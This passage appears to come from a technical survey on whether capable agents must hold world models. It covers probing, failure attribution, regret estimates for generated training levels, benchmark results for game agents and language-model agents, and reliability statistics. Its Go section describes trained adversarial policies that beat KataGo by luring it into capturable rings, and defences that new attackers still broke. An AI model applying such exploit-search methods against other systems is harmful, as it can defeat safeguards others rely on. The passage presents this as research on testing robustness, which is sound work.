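The rearranged formula also doesn't apply to what a probe reads from activations. The proof works because each error in the implied model corresponds to a suboptimal choice, and a probe's output has no such link to the agent's choices. If a probe gives 0.8 when the true probability is 0.5, the researcher may have trained it badly, or the network may contain a wrong number that the agent never uses. Neither fault limits how well the agent acts. Similarly, a probe that correctly reads 0.5 doesn't show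 that the agent bets well.

### A representation of the present is not a transition model

Most probes look for the present state, not for what each action would do next. The definition proposed by Li and colleagues covers only the present state and leaves the effects of actions to future work. Under this definition, a network has a world model if a simple function of its activations, often a linear one, gives the same description of the world as one would get by looking at the world directly. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

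- The model is **learned** if no equally simple function could read the same description from the network's input.
- It is **emergent** if no equally simple function could read it from the output, which would suggest that the task itself required it.
- It is **causal** if it determines some aspect of the output, so that editing it changes that aspect predictably.

One of their examples is a network that OpenAI researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and setting its value made the generated text positive or negative. This is a causal model of the reviewer's mood, but it doesn't include the effects of any action.

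The "learned" condition is especially important when testing the main theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes that the agent sees the whole state. If the courier's input already includes the words "near bank", finding the courier's location in its activations shows very little. A representation of the state is more informative when the agent must infer the state from incomplete observations, but the theorem doesn't apply in that case. Nayebi's result on partial observation is more relevant there, because it predicts that an agent's memory must distinguish certain histories.

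Probing for a transition model is harder, partly because a probe needs varied examples to learn from. The courier's location changes from step to step, but the crossing probability on its river is always 0.7, so a probe that output 0.7 regardless of the activations would score perfectly. The researcher must therefore compare many different transitions, or use an agent that works on rivers with different currents. Predicting the courier's next location isn't enough either, because an agent might represent only the results of its usual actions, while a transition model also covers the actions the agent rejects.

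### Do intervention tests assume what they try to prove?

Researchers often check a supposed world model by editing it and seeing whether the agent behaves as though the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to establish that an agent has a world model "risks circular reasoning". They argue that this amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. Richens and Everitt had already proved that an agent that does so across a wide enough range of interventions must have a causal model, so the researcher would be assuming the conclusion.

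Anyone who assumes that an agent behaves consistently can fairly be criticised, but an experiment can measure whether it does. The agent might not respond to an edit, or might respond wrongly. Even if it responds correctly to a few edits, they cover far less than the range of changes that Richens and Everitt require.

How much an edit assumes about the agent depends on what the researcher changes. If a researcher changes the courier's recorded location from "near bank" to "far bank", a lookup table with a sensible action for each bank will switch to the right one, without needing a transition model or any ability to cope with a changed river. Passing this test therefore shows only that the agent uses its record of where it is.

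Changing a stored crossing probability from 0.7 to 0.2 is a more demanding test. With 25 attempts, a good courier should then switch to "at most k" at k = 5 instead of k = 18. If its bets shift correctly for many such edits, it has shown something close to the robustness Richens and Everitt assume, since each edit acts as an announcement that the river has changed. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover this example, because the courier's actions affect its surroundings. Still, the warning is partly right, because much of the evidence for a model would come from the courier's competence across many altered rivers. The edits would add evidence about where the network stores the probability.

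The reasoning becomes circular if researchers try many probes, keep the ones whose edits produce the expected behaviour, and then cite that behaviour as evidence. It is also circular if they blame the probe whenever an edit fails. To avoid this, they can choose the probe and write down their predictions before testing them on new edits.

### Why failure does not show that a model is missing

An agent can know how its world works and still plan badly. A courier might store the correct probability of 0.7 but miscalculate which bet is more likely to win. Its implied model would then be wrong even though its internal model was right. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such knowledge and that a probe might find it. For the same reason, Lu and colleagues draw no conclusions about transitions on which an agent does poorly.

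In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a record of an agent's behaviour could be used to separate the two causes. They considered a planner that receives a world model as a separate input, and divided its loss relative to the best policy into two parts. The planner's part is the loss that would remain with the true model. The model's part is the amount by which switching to the true model would reduce the loss. This part can be negative, because a wrong model sometimes leads a poor planner to a better decision by accident.

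They prove that in some worlds the record can't reveal how large each part is, however many episodes it contains. In a river version of their example, the courier scores 1 for getting across and can wait, take a raft or use a footbridge. Waiting never works and the bridge always does. The courier's model wrongly predicts that all three will fail, and its planner compares only waiting and the raft, choosing to wait if they tie. The courier therefore always waits and scores 0.

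If the raft would always have worked, the model accounts for the whole loss, because the planner would have taken the raft if it had been given the true model. If the raft would never have worked, the planner accounts for the whole loss, because it would have ignored the bridge even with the true model. If the raft works 30 per cent of the time, the model accounts for 0.3 of the loss and the planner for 0.7. The record shows the courier waiting on the bank in every case. No method of estimating either share from this record can guarantee an average error below half the total loss, and always guessing an even split does as well.

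The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly how the planner works and what its model predicts. But the observer can only watch, and the missing information is about an action the courier never tries. If the courier sometimes took the raft, the observer could gradually learn from the record how often the raft works. The theorem therefore shows that some failures, but not necessarily all, are impossible to attribute from such a record.

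Zhu and colleagues also show how to separate the causes experimentally by giving the planner the true model, running it again and comparing the scores. If scores range from 0 to 1, their formula implies that 1,000 episodes each of the original agent, the agent with the true model and an optimal policy are enough to estimate both causes' contributions to within about 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence. They tested 400 pairs of small simulated worlds that produced the same record but differed in the result of one untried action. Collecting evidence about that action raised the accuracy of attribution from 50.25 per cent, roughly chance, to 100 per cent.

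This experiment requires an agent whose model can be replaced without changing its planner. Many trained networks don't have a separate model and planner, so there may be no clear way to tell how much each contributed to a failure. A tester can try something similar with a language-model agent by stating the true probabilities in the instructions. If the agent still bets badly, missing information is unlikely to be the only problem. If it bets better, it may have lacked the information, or it may have had it and failed to use it.

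## Measuring competence in agents trained on generated worlds

In most generated worlds nobody knows the best achievable score, so testers can't calculate a failure rate directly and have to use substitutes for that score.

Many of these substitutes come from unsupervised environment design, a family of training methods that try to choose levels with high regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. Dividing regret by the best achievable score gives the failure rate.

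### Finding the best achievable score

In a small world, a program can calculate the best achievable chance exactly. It finds the best action in every state at the last step, then works backwards. If a goal has ordered sub-goals, the program must also track how many the agent has completed, so 20 states and a depth of 50 give about 1,000 combinations, which a computer handles easily. The diagnostic goals are even easier, because the best chance on each is the larger of two binomial probabilities. Both calculations require the true transition probabilities, and both are infeasible for a 3D game, where the state includes the position and speed of every object.

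An easier option is to test only on levels that have a solution. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) did this with mazes and robot-navigation levels, keeping only those in which the agent could reach the goal. If actions have no random effects, the best achievable chance of success on such a level is 1, so the failure rate is one minus the success rate. This wouldn't work for the courier, whose best chance of crossing at the next step is 0.7. The method also compares the agent with one that already knows the layout. An agent that sees only nearby squares may have to search, and if it runs out of time in a dead end, that is partly because of its limited view.

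A tester can also train a rival on each level and treat the rival's score as the best achievable. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, FARR, which trains a separate policy for every level it evaluates. With a fixed amount of compute, a tester who trains better rivals can test fewer levels. If the agent and the rival both fail on a level, the agent appears to have no regret there.

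### Estimates from the agent's own experience

Most environment-design methods avoid this by estimating regret from the agent's own runs. They use the agent's value estimate, which is its network's prediction of how much more reward the agent will collect.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) estimates regret by taking the agent's highest score so far on a level and subtracting the agent's value estimate, averaged over the run. If the agent has never solved the level, its highest score is low, so the estimated regret is low even if a better agent would always succeed. Luck can also make the estimate too high. A perfect courier completes five crossings in a row 17 per cent of the time, so it will eventually score 1. MaxMC would then subtract the courier's accurate prediction at the start of a run, 0.17, from 1 and give a regret of 0.83, although no agent could do better.

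Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which the agent does better than it predicted and ignores the steps where it does worse. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that this seems backwards, since an agent on a hard level is more likely to do worse than it predicted than to do better.

Rutherford and colleagues checked both estimates in JaxNav, their simulated robot-navigation task. They took the best agent trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it almost never solved to those it almost always solved. They reran the agent on these levels and compared the estimates with its success rate. MaxMC rose slightly with success. PVL was weakly related to how inconsistent the agent was, but it varied so much that many levels the agent had mastered scored as highly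 as ones it was still learning.

The comparison used success rates rather than true regret, but these are enough to show the problem. JaxNav's movement is deterministic, so a level the agent has solved once can be solved every time, and regret on it falls as the success rate rises. A regret estimate that rises with success therefore tends, if anything, to rank levels in the wrong order. This also affected training. Existing methods had mostly stored practice levels that the agent could already solve, with average success rates between 84 and 97 per cent.

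Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by learnability instead, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Learnability works well for choosing practice levels but can't measure competence, because a level the agent always solves and one it never solves both score zero. The researchers also tried selecting solvable levels by one minus the success rate, a score that closely matched true regret. This worked about as well as learnability, which suggests that the problem was poor estimates of regret rather than the idea of training on it.

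Researchers have since proposed better estimates. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to PVL for how badly a separate network predicts the next state. The full method, which also favours levels that help the agent on other levels, raised the average solved rate on unfamiliar mazes by 22 per cent over the strongest earlier method after the same number of updates. But this estimate is a poor choice for testing the theorems, because it counts accurate prediction of transitions as part of low regret. A tester who used it to measure competence would be assuming part of the conclusion.

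Mead and colleagues' estimate, maximised negative advantage, detects when an agent reached a good position and then wasted it. Suppose an agent's predicted score is 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.8 when it reaches a door, but it then wanders off. If the maze has no randomness and both predictions are accurate, a better agent could repeat the same moves to the door and score at least 0.8 on average, so the regret is at least 0.5. In practice, predictions can be too optimistic, so the method looks only a limited number of steps ahead and averages over several horizons.

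To avoid rewarding impossible levels, Mead and colleagues also assign zero regret to any level the agent has never solved. This is sensible for training, but in a competence test it would score the agent's worst failures the same as levels it had mastered. In mazes where the agent had to fetch a key, replaying levels chosen by their estimate produced much better agents than replaying those chosen by MaxMC or PVL. That is good evidence that the estimate finds useful practice levels, but not that it measures regret accurately. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still lists regret misestimation as "a fundamental challenge" for the field.

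### The worst few per cent of levels

An average can hide a small group of levels on which an agent does very badly. Rutherford and colleagues therefore measured the tail success rate, known in the literature as conditional value at risk (CVaR), as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Run the agent ten times on each.
3. Select the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
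4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its average success in the new runs.

The last step corrects for bad luck. An agent that solves every level 90 per cent of the time will, by chance, do badly on some levels in its first ten runs. Its success rate on the worst 100 of the 10,000 levels will average about 58 per cent. When the tester runs those 100 levels again, the average will return to about 90 per cent.

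Even with the rerun, the result tends to overstate the agent's competence. Suppose the agent solves 1 per cent of levels half the time and the rest 90 per cent of the time. Ten runs are too few to identify the hard levels reliably, so about a third of the 100 selected levels will be ordinary ones on which the agent was unlucky. In the rerun, the agent will solve the selected levels about 64 per cent of the time on average, although the true figure for the hardest 1 per cent is 50 per cent. More runs in step 2 would reduce this error.

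In single-robot navigation, all the training methods had similar average success rates across levels. On the worst levels, agents trained on high-learnability levels did better than those trained with MaxMC, PVL or random levels, for a wide range of α. In Minigrid, a standard set of small mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed test levels, but the learnability agents were again clearly better on the worst levels. Halving the maximum number of walls largely removed the differences in Minigrid. The success rate on the worst levels therefore depends on the program that generates the levels, and an agent can look robust because that program rarely produces a hard one.

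The tail success rate is a compromise between Nayebi's average and the worst case of Richens and colleagues, but it is computed over sampled levels instead of goals. A tester could apply the same four steps to a random sample of goals in one fixed world.

### What random sampling can establish

Suppose an agent passes all 10,000 levels in a random sample. An agent that fails on 0.03 per cent of all levels would do this about 5 per cent of the time, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the agent's failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent.

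This assumes that the tester can tell whether the agent passes a level, which is uncertain when the agent's success varies from run to run. An agent that solves a level 90 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in ten runs out of ten. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate on one level is at least 90 per cent, a tester needs 29 runs without a failure. To show this for all 10,000 levels with the same overall confidence, the tester needs 116 flawless runs on each, or 1.16 million in total. Even an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on each level would pass this test on only 31 per cent of levels. A practical test would have to allow some failures and use more runs.

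Sampling is much better suited to a premise about averages. If an agent attempts each of 10,000 random solvable levels once and always succeeds, its average failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent, again with 95 per cent confidence. At most 0.3 per cent of levels can then have a failure rate above 0.1, since otherwise the average would be higher. Testing Nayebi's premise requires the same kind of evidence, but from diagnostic goals.

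When a premise sets a limit for every goal, a single goal on which the agent clearly exceeds that limit refutes the premise, but no random sample can confirm it. In a small world, a tester can check every diagnostic goal instead of sampling. That is enough to apply the error formula of Richens and colleagues, but not to establish their full premise.

### XLand agents in 2021 and 2023

DeepMind made the largest early attempt to train one agent for a wide range of goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, which generates 3D worlds and games to play in them. The agent sees the world in first person and receives a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A goal can offer several alternatives. The agent earns a point for every step on which its goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute episode.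 Other players may compete or cooperate with it.

The test set combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven sets of other players, giving 11,746 tasks. The researchers didn't know the best achievable score on these tasks, so they compared the agent with the best mixture of policies from a pool of trained agents. They reported these relative scores by percentile, because an average would hide failures on rare tasks. They also reported participation, the share of tasks on which the agent earned any reward.

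The final agent participated in 95 per cent of the tasks. Its median score was 112 per cent of the comparison score, and its 10th percentile was 82 per cent. A median above 100 per cent shows that the comparison policies weren't optimal, so these percentages don't give failure rates. Participation is an even weaker measure, since it requires only one rewarded step out of 900. An earlier version of the agent participated in 91 per cent of tasks, but its 10th percentile score was only 23 per cent.

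Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks on which the agent earned nothing and judged them all impossible. Most required it to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. Excluding these tasks raised participation to 100 per cent. The explanations are plausible, but the researchers looked for them only after the agent had failed. It would be stricter to establish which tasks are solvable before testing the agent, as Rutherford and colleagues did, because researchers who check afterwards may be tempted to excuse a real failure.

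We can rarely put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate, but we can for the 42 hand-written tasks, which include hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points on these tasks, and no policy can score more than 900, so it achieved at least 65 per cent of the best possible score on average. If we apply the failure-rate formula to points instead of chances of success, its average failure rate was at most 0.35. It might still have failed completely on a few of the tasks.

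Every XLand goal is a condition on a single moment, so it can't require the agent to do one thing and then another, although the agent may need several steps to satisfy it. In the theorems' terms, these goals have a depth of 1. Counting rewarded steps penalises delay, so the scores measure more than whether the agent eventually satisfies a goal, but they don't measure its competence on ordered goals.

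The successor system varied the rules of the world as well as the goals. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, introduced an agent called AdA and a version of XLand in which objects can react with each other. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The agent may see these rules in full, in part or not at all. It can attempt a task several times and remember earlier attempts, but its network doesn't train further.

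The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks, 30 hand-written tasks for one player and 28 for two. On more than 80 per cent of the generated single-player tasks, AdA's score improved when it had more attempts. The team estimated the best achievable score by training a copy of AdA further on the test tasks. The copy is a stronger comparison than an unrelated agent, but it may share AdA's weaknesses. If neither can use a certain kind of tool, AdA can appear close to the best possible score even when it is failing.

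Comparing AdA with human players helped expose such failures. On the 30 single-player tasks, AdA improved with practice about as quickly as the humans did, but it couldn't solve a few tasks that they could, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Better results were therefore possible on these tasks, so AdA would break any useful limit on how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, if that limit had to hold for every goal. AdA also solved some tasks that the humans didn't, so human scores aren't a reliable measure of the best possible result.

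This version of XLand contains more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Even if AdA had passed all 1,000 generated tests, it could still have failed up to about 0.3 per cent of all possible tasks, or about 3 × 10³⁷.

AdA is nevertheless closer than most agents to the premise of Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires that the agent be given a description of each change to its environment. AdA has something like that description when it can see the new reaction rules. But a new reaction isn't one of the theorem's local interventions, and AdA's actions alter the parts of the world that determine its reward.

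### Generalist game players in 2025 and 2026

Newer agents start from large models already trained on language and images, and they play commercial games. *SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, describes an agent built on Gemini that follows written instructions. The agent sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) still presents SIMA 2 as Google DeepMind's general game player.

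In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players on average. It was weaker at combat and gathering resources. These human scores are only a rough substitute for the best achievable score, because some time limits were as short as three seconds and people often ran out of time. The SIMA Team also tested people without time limits and treated those results as an approximate maximum.

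Some of SIMA 2's tests contain a sequence of instructions, and the agent passes only if it completes them all. These tests are closer to the theorems' ordered goals than anything in XLand. But the agent receives each instruction only after finishing the one before, so it never has to plan for the whole sequence. The human players received all the steps at the start.

*ZETA* (2026) tested an agent on *Grand Theft Auto V*, a large open-world game. It split ten story missions into 47 subtasks and gave the agent five attempts at each. The agent succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts and solved 81 per cent of the subtasks at least once. It failed all five attempts at the other nine subtasks. This shows that its failures were concentrated on particular subtasks, because if it had a 66 per cent chance of success on every subtask, five attempts would almost always include a success. Five failures don't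 prove that the agent can't do a subtask, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Each subtask began from a saved point in the game, so the results don't measure how often the agent could complete a mission from start to finish. If a mission had five subtasks, each with an independent 66 per cent chance of success, the agent would complete it about 13 per cent of the time.

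The same tests show how much a failure rate depends on the rules of play. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, controlling the game directly, scored 36 per cent when the game kept running while it thought and 74 per cent when the game paused, with the same knowledge of the game in both conditions. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 games, always pauses the game so that its scores reflect decisions and not speed. Pausing suits a test of the theorems, which assume that the world doesn't change until the agent acts. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a success rate applies only to the timing, observations and controls under which researchers measured it.

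Other recent agents are just as uneven. In *Apprentice* (2026), an agent succeeded in 58 per cent of its runs across nine small games, compared with 18 per cent for the best general-purpose model. Its success rate was 90 per cent in the obstacle-jumping game Chrome Dino but 17.5 per cent in the 3D running game Temple Run 2, where it got 93 per cent of the way to its targets. A tester who treated that progress score as the success rate would estimate a failure rate of 0.07. The correct figure would be about 0.83 if a perfect player could always reach the target.

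*GameWAM* (2026) tested an agent trained on Minecraft, without further training, on VoxeLibre, a similar game with different graphics and mechanics. The agent succeeded in 71 of 120 runs. It chopped down trees 85 per cent of the time but killed a cow only 10 per cent of the time. *NitroGen*, another agent, trained across many games, had success rates in unfamiliar games up to 52 per cent higher than those of agents trained from scratch. This is good evidence that skills transfer between games, but a relative gain doesn't measure how close an agent is to the best achievable score, since a rise from 10 to 15 per cent would count as a 50 per cent improvement.

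### Searching for failures

A random test is unlikely to find a rare weakness, so a tester can train a program to look for one. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of the program and could query KataGo's network to find out how it would respond, but it couldn't see the network's weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the ring, a danger KataGo didn't detect. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this opponent wins more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. One of the researchers learned the strategy and won without a computer's help. The attack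 also works on several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

We can estimate KataGo's failure rate against a fixed opponent because that opponent's moves are part of the environment. KataGo's developers later trained it on positions from this attack, and the new version never lost to the original opponent. The best achievable chance of winning must therefore be close to 1, and the earlier version's failure rate against this opponent was about 0.97.

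KataGo chooses its moves by searching ahead. Its designers built in the rules of Go, so it has an exact model of what each move does to the board, but not of how its opponent will reply. It still misjudged which stones were safe. An agent can therefore have a perfect model of what its own moves do and still fail badly.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and new opponents beat all of them. The first used KataGo networks that had already been trained on positions from the attack. The second put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the original design was at fault.

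| Defended program | Opponent | Opponent's win rate | KataGo's search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Newly trained, using a different trick | 91% | 512 visits |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Newly trained, using a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained, using a long ring | 81% | 512 visits |

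A visit is one step of KataGo's search, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. More search usually helped the defender but didn't make it safe from attack. The opponent in the first row needed only about 6 per cent of the computing power used to train its target, and the one in the last row needed less than 5 per cent.

After nine rounds of training, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games against the attacks it had practised on, but a new opponent beat it in four games out of five. A tester who used only the practised attacks would have wrongly concluded that it was robust. A search that finds no weaknesses is therefore limited evidence of robustness, and how strong that evidence is depends on how much the search differed from the agent's training.

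A tester could search for hard goals in the same way, by training a program to propose goals on which the agent does badly. Without a way to distinguish hard goals from impossible ones, the program would propose impossible ones. Diagnostic goals avoid this problem because they are all achievable.

### Which premises these agents meet

No result described here shows that an agent meets any of the theorems' competence premises. Some agents fail a limit on every goal, while for others the tests are inconclusive.

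| Agent | Limit on failure for every goal | Ordered goals | Changes to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze and navigation agents (Rutherford and colleagues) | Not tested; the goal is always to reach a location | Not tested | New layouts |
| XLand agent (2021) | Not established; best achievable scores unknown | Not tested | New layouts and players |
| AdA (2023) | Fails; humans solve some tasks that it can't | Not tested | New layouts and rules, some of them announced |
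| SIMA 2 (2025) | Not established; below human players on average | Tested, with one instruction at a time | New starting points and games |
| *ZETA* agent (2026) | Not established; no success in five attempts on nine subtasks | Not tested; each subtask starts separately | Not tested |
| KataGo before the defences | Fails against a trained opponent | Not tested; the only goal is to win | New opponents |

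Even if these agents had performed perfectly, the main theorem of Richens and colleagues wouldn't apply to them, because their environments don't meet its assumptions. XLand, SIMA 2's games and *Grand Theft Auto V* hide part of the state from the agent. AdA can use up an object it needs, and a finished game of Go can't resume.

Nayebi's premise for fully visible worlds would be easier to test, since it limits only an average, but none of these studies gave an agent the diagnostic bets the premise requires. XLand's goals already allow alternatives, which the bets need, but the goals would also have to refer to the agent's first action and to events in a fixed order. The agent would need training on these new goals, and the world would have to be small enough for the tester to know its true transition probabilities.

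## Measuring competence in language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results as text. The agent accepts almost any goal a person can write down, so it resembles the theorems' goal-conditioned policy more closely than most game-playing agents do. The difficulty is its environment, which is often a live computer system that other people are also using.

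### States, actions, goals and depth

For example, if an agent handles refunds for a shop, the state includes the shop's database, the unread messages, the customer's intentions and the date. The agent observes only the text it has received so far. It acts by writing a message or calling a tool, such as a database command. Its goal is the customer's request, which may emerge only over several messages.

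Depth is harder to measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways to measure the length of a run, including tool calls, elapsed time and tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). In one example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two outside changes, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Action counts also mix failure with difficulty, since repeated mistakes can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. The closest match to the theorems' depth is the number of sub-goals that the task itself requires the agent to complete in sequence.

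Most assumptions of the main theorem of Richens and colleagues fail in this setting. The agent can't see files it hasn't opened, websites change overnight, and the number of possible texts is only technically finite. The policy isn't fixed either, because a provider can update a model without changing its name, and a new scaffold makes a new agent. Even a frozen model's behavior varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, even with random word choice turned off wherever the model allowed it. Rounding differences and server load can cause this.

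A small text world with known rules removes many of these problems:

| Theorem's term | Typical language-model agent | Small text world |
|---|---|---|
| State | Files, databases, other people, the date | The agent's location, repeated in every message |
| Action | Any message or tool call | One of two permitted words |
| Goal | An instruction, possibly vague or incomplete | A precise bet with a fixed meaning |
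| Depth | Rarely recorded | Set by the tester |
| Transition probabilities | Unknown and changing | Known and constant |
| Policy | Model, scaffold, settings and instructions, any of which may change | All of these frozen, but choices still vary |

The text world can't make the agent deterministic, so the results of Nayebi and Cifuentes, which allow random choices, suit language models better than the main theorem does.

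### Success rate and reliability

A success rate of 90 per cent can describe very different agents. Suppose agent A has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. Researchers often report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. With eight independent attempts per task, pass^k averaged over tasks is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent, for agent A and 90 per cent for agent B. The more lenient pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

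| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| All of eight attempts succeed, averaged over tasks | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight succeeds, averaged over tasks | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Worst failure rate, if every task is solvable | 0.1 | 1 |

Agent B scores twice as high as Agent A on pass^k, but it breaks any limit on failure that must hold for every goal, while Agent A meets a limit of 0.1. High consistency across reruns therefore does not show that an agent satisfies the competence premise. Pass^k also counts bad luck as unreliability. A perfect courier with a 0.7 chance of crossing at the next step has only a 6 per cent chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs.

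To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, researchers usually calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. Estimates like this are right on average but extremely noisy for a single task. Nine successes would have given 20 per cent, and ten would have given 100 per cent. *AgentWorld* therefore interprets the 2.2 per cent too literally, as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate were 80 per cent, that chance would be about 17 per cent. The estimates are useful only when averaged over many tasks or based on many more runs.

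### Testing whether failures are independent

The simplest way to test whether an agent's chance of success varies from task to task is to run it twice on each task. If every task has the same 90 per cent chance of success and the runs are independent, both runs will succeed on about 81 tasks in 100, with a standard deviation of about four. If the agent always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest, both runs will succeed on about 90. The share of tasks on which both runs succeed, minus the square of the overall success rate, estimates the variance of that chance across tasks.

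METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks that people have also attempted, has repeated many of its runs. Zhao reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that all the runs of a task ended the same way in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. METR's agents therefore resemble agent B more than agent A, and their average success rates hide tasks on which they nearly always fail.

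This test doesn't show whether runs of the same task are independent. A server fault could spoil an afternoon's runs, for example, and make a task look impossible. A tester can check for this by comparing pairs of runs made together with pairs made on different days. If the pairs made together agree more often, ten runs from one afternoon provide less evidence than ten independent runs would.

### Success on longer tasks

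METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person needs. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, but only 25 minutes for 80 per cent success. By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval was wide because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model.

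METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models still do better on tasks with automatically checkable results than on those requiring judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

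The time a task takes humans is a poor measure of its depth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were about as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. The human times are also uncertain. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people changed the estimated time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

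Benchmarks of computer use also find that success falls with length:

| Test | Models | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by human time | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 20–24% under 45 minutes | At most 10% at 137–163 minutes |
| *APPSim-Bench* (2026), by required steps on a phone | GPT-5 | 44% for up to five steps | 14% in the longest group |
| *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), same tasks extended in stages | GPT-5-mini; Claude 4 Sonnet | 93%; 96% | 7%; 4% |

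The last row of the table is already out of date, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which played *Grand Theft Auto V* in the tests described earlier, is newer than every model listed. *APPSim-Bench* also tested models newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro had the best result on the longest tasks, at 33 per cent.

Long tasks may be harder for reasons other than length. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) reduced this problem by comparing tasks within each of six families, measuring length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Success fell as tasks got longer in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and family. Longer tasks within a family may still differ in other ways, so the analysis can't prove that length causes failure.

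A step limit can also exaggerate the effect of task length. In *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web-browsing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5 per cent with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5 per cent with 200. The theorems' "eventually" goals have no such limit, so a tester should check whether failed runs ran out of steps.

Zhao proves that many time-horizon curves cannot be used to work out how often an agent makes an irrecoverable mistake at each step. When tasks differ in difficulty, the runs that go a long time without such a mistake tend to be on the easier tasks, so the risk can appear to fall as a task goes on even if it is constant or rising within each task. If the horizon for 80 per cent success is less than a quarter of the horizon for 50 per cent, the fitted curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk. This applies to GPT-5, whose 80 per cent horizon was about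 0.18 times its 50 per cent horizon.

Zhao also compared shorter and longer versions of the same task. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A tester therefore can't reliably calculate competence at depth 50 from a measurement at depth 5, and has to measure it at each depth.

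### Reruns, paraphrases and changed rules

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) distinguishes consistency across identical runs, robustness to rewording, and tolerance of technical faults. Rabanser and colleagues measured all three in 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after excluding τ-bench tasks with known errors. Each model attempted every task five times.

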